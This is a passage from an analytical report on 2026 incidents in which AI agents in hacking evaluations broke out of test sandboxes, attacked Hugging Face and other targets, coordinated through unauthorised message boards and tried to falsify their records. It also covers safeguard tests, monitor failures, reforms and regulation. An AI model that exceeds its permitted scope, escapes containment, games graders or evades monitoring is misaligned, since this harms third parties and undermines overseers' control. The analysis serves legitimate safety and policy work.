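Both companies also asked which of their safeguards would have prevented the incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. It found that the instructions and surrounding software of its production ChatGPT service could cut the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold, similar to the effect of Codex's set-up. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI does not give the underlying rates.

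Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large group. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven. They would have had less help and encouragement from each other, but one working exploit or stolen credential can be enough. It would also be useful to know whether the production instructions lower a model's score on the hacking tasks. If they don't, evaluators have little reason to leave the instructions out.

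OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which OpenAI added only later, should have been standard.

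A warning more than a day before the breach could have prevented it, but perhaps not the takeover of a customer's program at Modal, which happened two days before the breach. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one acted on the one on 27 June.

Anthropic tested several existing safeguards on its first three incidents. The table shows the share of the model's actions that each safeguard would have flagged or blocked.

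| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for hacking on released models | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| "Auto mode", which checks a coding agent's actions before they run | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident; no share given |

The classifiers look most effective, since a single flag is enough to end a session. They would have ended these sessions almost immediately because the task was described as a hacking exercise. They also flagged many actions against the intended targets before the models had reached the internet. The result confirms that a customer would have great difficulty using a released Claude model for such an attack, but it does not show that the classifiers can distinguish an authorised target from a stranger's computer.

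Auto mode is more selective, but it failed to stop most of the internal research model's actions, probably because they resembled a normal exercise, which it was instructed to permit. When auto mode did block an action, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. The offline monitor caught the internal research model but missed Mythos 5. Together, the two safeguards would have caught all three incidents, although three cases are far too few to show that their failures are independent.

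All these tests have the advantage of hindsight. Suppose that engineers write five versions of a monitor, each of which would catch half of all future incidents. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one catches a given past incident is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent.

The engineers can then choose that version and truthfully report that it would have caught the incident, but it will still miss half of new incidents. False alarms also matter, because a monitor that flagged every run would have caught the attack on Hugging Face too. OpenAI does not say how often its new system alerts staff to harmless activity.

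Anthropic's results for the classifiers and auto mode are less affected by this problem, because the company had not designed either for accidental escapes from a test. But it cannot easily use them in hacking tests, where they would flag too much. For those tests, it relies on the blocking monitor it built in August, which it says reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. The visa applications and the false police tip would be a fairer test of that monitor, because Anthropic did not know about them when it built the monitor.

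## What organisations missed, and what they changed

When engineers test a safeguard on an old incident, hindsight leads them to overrate the safeguard and judge the people on duty too harshly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975 with an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings and asked how likely each ending had been. Readers rated the ending they had heard as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

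A fair judgement of the 2026 failures can use only what staff could have known at the time. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a useful test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. People should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the chance of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose that pausing a hacking test for a day costs $50,000 and an escape would cost $10 million. A pause is then worthwhile once the chance of an escape that it would prevent is above 0.5 per cent. Both sums are invented, but they show that staff didn't have to imagine an attack on Hugging Face to justify a pause. They only needed good reason to think that some kind of escape had become a little too likely.

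### Warnings that OpenAI already had

Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI responded that it takes security concerns seriously and recognises a need to move faster.

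Reporters tend to find the warnings that came true, so these emails don't show how many other warnings the executives received or how many came to nothing. But the employees were mainly describing existing conditions, so an executive could have checked whether anyone was monitoring the tests without estimating the chance of an attack. A remedy was also available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company already monitored the written reasoning of models in many advanced training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. The company did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the attack.

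Some staff may also have known that the problem went beyond one test. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, although the researchers may have learned this only during the investigation. Senator Blumenthal's office cites a Time article in which an unnamed employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies.

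Another early sign was discovered only later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, traced suspicious activity on Hugging Face back to 13 May. He found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers agreed that the agents seemed to be looking for a way in, but found no evidence that they succeeded.

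Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching this activity could have prevented the July attack. That is possible, but a few odd files would have been easy to dismiss on their own. They would have looked more serious alongside the message board and forbidden internet access that a team at OpenAI saw two weeks later.

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should have". "Should have" is fair for the alert of 27 June, because a pause would have had few downsides.

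The details of the attack were much harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, later listed the mistaken assumptions she had held before she started. She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, and had suspected that reports of agents leaving notes were a garbled account of something more ordinary. She had also assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. She had not expected them to risk their own success for the group, or to try so hard to falsify their records.

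Cotra works on AI risk and already knew that an attack had happened, so her surprise is good evidence that few people could have described it in advance. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's staff, because some had seen agents using a message board in May. Stopping the run in June also did not require anyone to understand why the agents were writing to each other.

### How odd signals become routine

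The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar problem in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In cold weather, rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had concluded that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule.

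When engineers first saw damage that the design did not allow for, they investigated it, calculated that the seals still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. Similar damage on a later flight then fell within the risk they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal, partly because nothing bad has followed from it.

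A good record is weak protection against this mistake. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be

(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 38 per cent.

Looking only at cases where something went wrong can also hide a danger. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers worried about the cold looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals and could not show a clear pattern. When the presidential commission later included the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at about 17 °C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at about 19 °C or above.

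Normalisation of deviance plausibly explains why OpenAI's run was allowed to continue in June, because alarming activity is routine in a hacking test. It could also explain why AISI did not reconsider internet access that had caused no trouble with weaker models. It explains the restart on 7 July less well, because the leaders of OpenAI's response had not heard about the message board and so could not have grown used to it.

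Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits the restart better. Dividing work among teams can keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. The executives' reply to the two employees also resembles the pressure to keep launching that she found at NASA. But these explanations are still tentative, because the public evidence about OpenAI is mostly the company's own reports and a few anonymous remarks, while Vaughan had years to study a large archive of internal documents.

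OpenAI did halt access to a model after similar behaviour in another setting. IT Brief New Zealand describes a limited internal rollout of a model that could work for long periods and kept probing its surroundings after reaching a restriction. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring restricted use. Sandbox probing is easier to recognise as a fault in an assistant that staff use for work than in a hacking test, where it can look like part of the task.

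In February, Claude Mythos Preview began addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the tasks that seemed to have caused the habit. This didn't prevent the later incidents, but it shows that a developer can respond to strange behaviour before it does harm.

### The shared drains at Pirbright

In Irregular's tests, the way the developers and the tester divided the work made it easy for each to assume the other had checked the connection. Such an arrangement can fail even when the people involved know about the weak point, as happened in a laboratory leak in England.

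In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious livestock infection, appeared on a farm in Surrey. A few miles away, at Pirbright, the Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine company Merial both worked with the virus on one site. Each treated its waste before releasing it into shared drains that led to a final treatment plant. Official investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the drains before reaching the plant, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil off the site. The disease reached eight farms.

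People at the site had worried for years that the pipes were old. The institute, Merial and Defra, the government department responsible for farming, had discussed replacing them, but nobody had provided the money. The institute and Merial shared the pipes, but Merial handled much larger volumes of virus, and the two disputed who was to blame for the leak. Defra licensed the site and also paid for some of the work there. A later review recommended giving the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, which was not a customer of the site.

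The first treatment did not have to kill all the virus in the waste because a second treatment followed. Safety therefore depended on the pipe between them, since the second treatment could only work on waste that reached it. Similarly, a developer could remove a model's safeguards because it expected the tester's network to be sealed, while the tester relied on a shared understanding of which tests needed the internet.

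Adding a second responsible party can even make a check less likely. Suppose that a company with sole responsibility checks the connection 90 per cent of the time. If two companies each expect the other to do it, each might check only half the time. The chance that nobody checks then rises from 10 per cent to

0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent.

The comparison with Pirbright is limited because no public evidence shows that Irregular or its customers knew about the open connection. OpenAI's package server is closer in that respect, since staff had seen agents misuse it before the July attack, but unlike Pirbright it had only one operator.

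### The reforms and what each can do

The table groups the main reforms by function. AISI described some of its changes as still in progress when it announced them in August.

| Reform | Who adopted it | Known failure it answers | Value against an unknown failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block connections by default, with independent controls | OpenAI, Anthropic and its partners; AISI is adding finer controls | Open connections and escape through a shared service | High, because it also blocks routes nobody has listed |
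| Check the seal before each run | Anthropic and its partners | A connection left open by mistake | Moderate, because the check may miss an unusual route |
| State the scope as an instruction | Anthropic and its partners | A false statement that the test is offline | Limited, because the model has to obey |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Anthropic and its partners; AISI | Agents looking for a way around an impossible task | Moderate, because it removes one reason to look for any route |
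| Monitor live and stop a run | Anthropic and its partners, OpenAI, AISI | Break-ins that nobody noticed for weeks or months | Moderate, because the monitor has to recognise the problem |
| Pause unless staff can rule out danger within 30 minutes | OpenAI | An alert that did not lead anyone to stop the run | High once an alert arrives, because staff need not understand the cause |

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate network controls, one at the sandbox and the other in the surrounding infrastructure. Other controls are meant to stop the code from changing its own boundaries. The company also removed the package server from the research environment where the escape happened. These layers should fail together less often than the old ones did, but an agent can still reach a dangerous destination if somebody mistakenly approves it on both network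 controls' lists.

In August, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to several practices. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model. The organisations should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends doing this offline and ideally inside a second sandbox.

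A short trial can easily miss an escape that works only once in 1,000 attempts, so Anthropic advises partners to test at length before an evaluation they will run hundreds or thousands of times.

Every prompt should also state the permitted targets and actions, and partners should give this scope to the monitor. The monitor can then compare the model's actions with the scope, which addresses Irregular's difficulty in telling an exercise from a real attack. These practices are clearer than the arrangements they replaced, but they make the partner responsible for testing whether the environment is sealed, so a second check by the developer would still be useful.

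Evaluators can easily confirm that a task has a solution if somebody has already solved it. But they also want some of the hardest tasks, to find the limit of a model's ability, and those may have no known solution. For those tasks, it is better to give the model a safe way to give up. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

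The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody could give a reason to stop it.

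The two half-hour periods could still add up to an hour, enough time for agents to take roughly 150 actions at the rate implied by Hugging Face's count for July. That delay is much shorter than the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the runs. OpenAI is also working on ways to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. Anthropic's monitor acts faster because it blocks flagged actions before they run, but it doesn't stop dangerous actions that it fails to flag.

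Frequent false alarms could weaken the pause rule, because responders may start to assume that the next alert is harmless and go back to treating deviations as normal. Anthropic has already found reviewers dismissing correct warnings about training tasks, and is tightening its rules for dismissing warnings.

OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must report upwards, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. This change responds most directly to the failure in early July, when word of the message board did not reach the people deciding on the restart. In October, METR reported that a review by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had still found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

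### What the changes cost

Some of the reforms make tests less realistic. A real attacker can look up a manual or download a new tool, so a model that cannot do so may score below its true ability. A developer relying on that score may release the model with protections that are too weak. AISI hopes finer network controls will keep most of the realism. Anthropic will consider allowing internet access for a partner's test of an unreleased model if it can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope.

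The failures also disrupted research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It also stopped all work with the internal model behind most of the attack and with models derived from it. Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks.

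During a security effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. But the effort did not prevent the July incidents, because it did not cover outside evaluations.

Neither company has published a total cost, so outsiders cannot apply Hand's formula with real figures. But several of the cheapest reforms, such as a clear sentence about scope or an automatic connection check, would have been worth adopting even if an incident had seemed very unlikely.

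### Six days at OpenAI

The companies wrote most of the accounts of their own failures. The main exception is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, though OpenAI set many of the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first two days, then invited them back to see more data and run more experiments.

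The parties agreed on seven questions. OpenAI requested the last one, which asked whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation would cover. The investigators could ask for data but could not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

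OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Critics argued that the team was far too small and the questions too narrow. Some said the investigation was not independent at all, because a company that disliked the result could refuse to invite the investigators next time. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators any information and why it had provided data from such a limited period.

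METR acknowledges part of this criticism. It needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating what to remove. But it stands by its findings and regards the exercise as a strong precedent. It credits OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted records and answering questions openly.

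More time would have helped, but people still could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 records. If each record contained a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person would need about 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all, and many were longer than that. Investigators will therefore need AI for much of the reading, though they could use a model from a different company to check the first model's work.

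Despite the restrictions, METR published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI. It reported evidence that agents had known their attack was out of scope, and it disagreed with OpenAI about their main motive. The more serious limitation is that METR could not ask the questions on which a company has most to lose, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

### What the authorities can ask, and what companies must report

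US senators have asked companies for some of the missing information. In the August letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked whether the company had followed its own standards for isolating tests, whether staff had watched the run live, and whether the assigned task could be solved. She also requested the full transcripts and details of any earlier incidents, and set a deadline of 7 September. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions for a planned subcommittee investigation. A senator's letter can put pressure on a company to answer but does not by itself compel it to.

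In an article carried by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, point out that no government agency has the authority and expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes a bipartisan bill that would instead require accredited auditors to check the security of the most powerful models. Audits could find weaknesses before an incident, and an investigator could later establish why people had not acted on them. State legislators from California, New York and Illinois have asked the companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

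Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The law covers models that a company uses only internally, but its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

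The remaining category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to bring out such behaviour. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents met this definition when they tried to falsify their records, since ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated grader, so the argument is far from certain. The break-ins at Irregular's tests, including the three that Google kept quiet about, would probably not qualify.

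New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would have covered some cases of a model acting without a user's request, if they showed an increased risk of very serious harm. Legislators later brought the law closer to California's, and the shorter deadline will make little difference for incidents that companies do not have to report.

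Both laws are therefore better suited to disasters than to near misses. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A rule based on the harm done treats those cases very differently, even if the same laboratory weakness caused both.

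### What aviation does differently

After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without the airline's consent. The board is separate from the aviation regulator and can demand evidence. It needs the manufacturer's knowledge, so it lets companies supply facts and engineers, but they do not decide the cause. It aims to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

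A separate system deals with near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

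Partly in response, the regulator created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and chose NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run it. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

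AI developers could benefit from something similar because they share testers and software and make similar types of mistake. An early report of one open connection in Irregular's exercises might have protected its other customers. METR has proposed that companies keep systematic records of agents acting against their developers' intentions and investigate the most serious cases, which would be a good start. Such records could also help with the problem Vaughan found, since a team that sees one odd event could learn that other teams have seen it too.

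Confidentiality would be harder to arrange than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a few details could identify the company. A company also can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, so the reporting system would have to be combined with regular searches of old records.

Employees would also need to trust any system for reporting problems. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI fired safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The reasons for the firings are disputed, but whatever they were, such a case could discourage others from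 reporting a problem. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but someone who had noticed only a few strange messages on a package server in May might reasonably have wondered whether the law applied.
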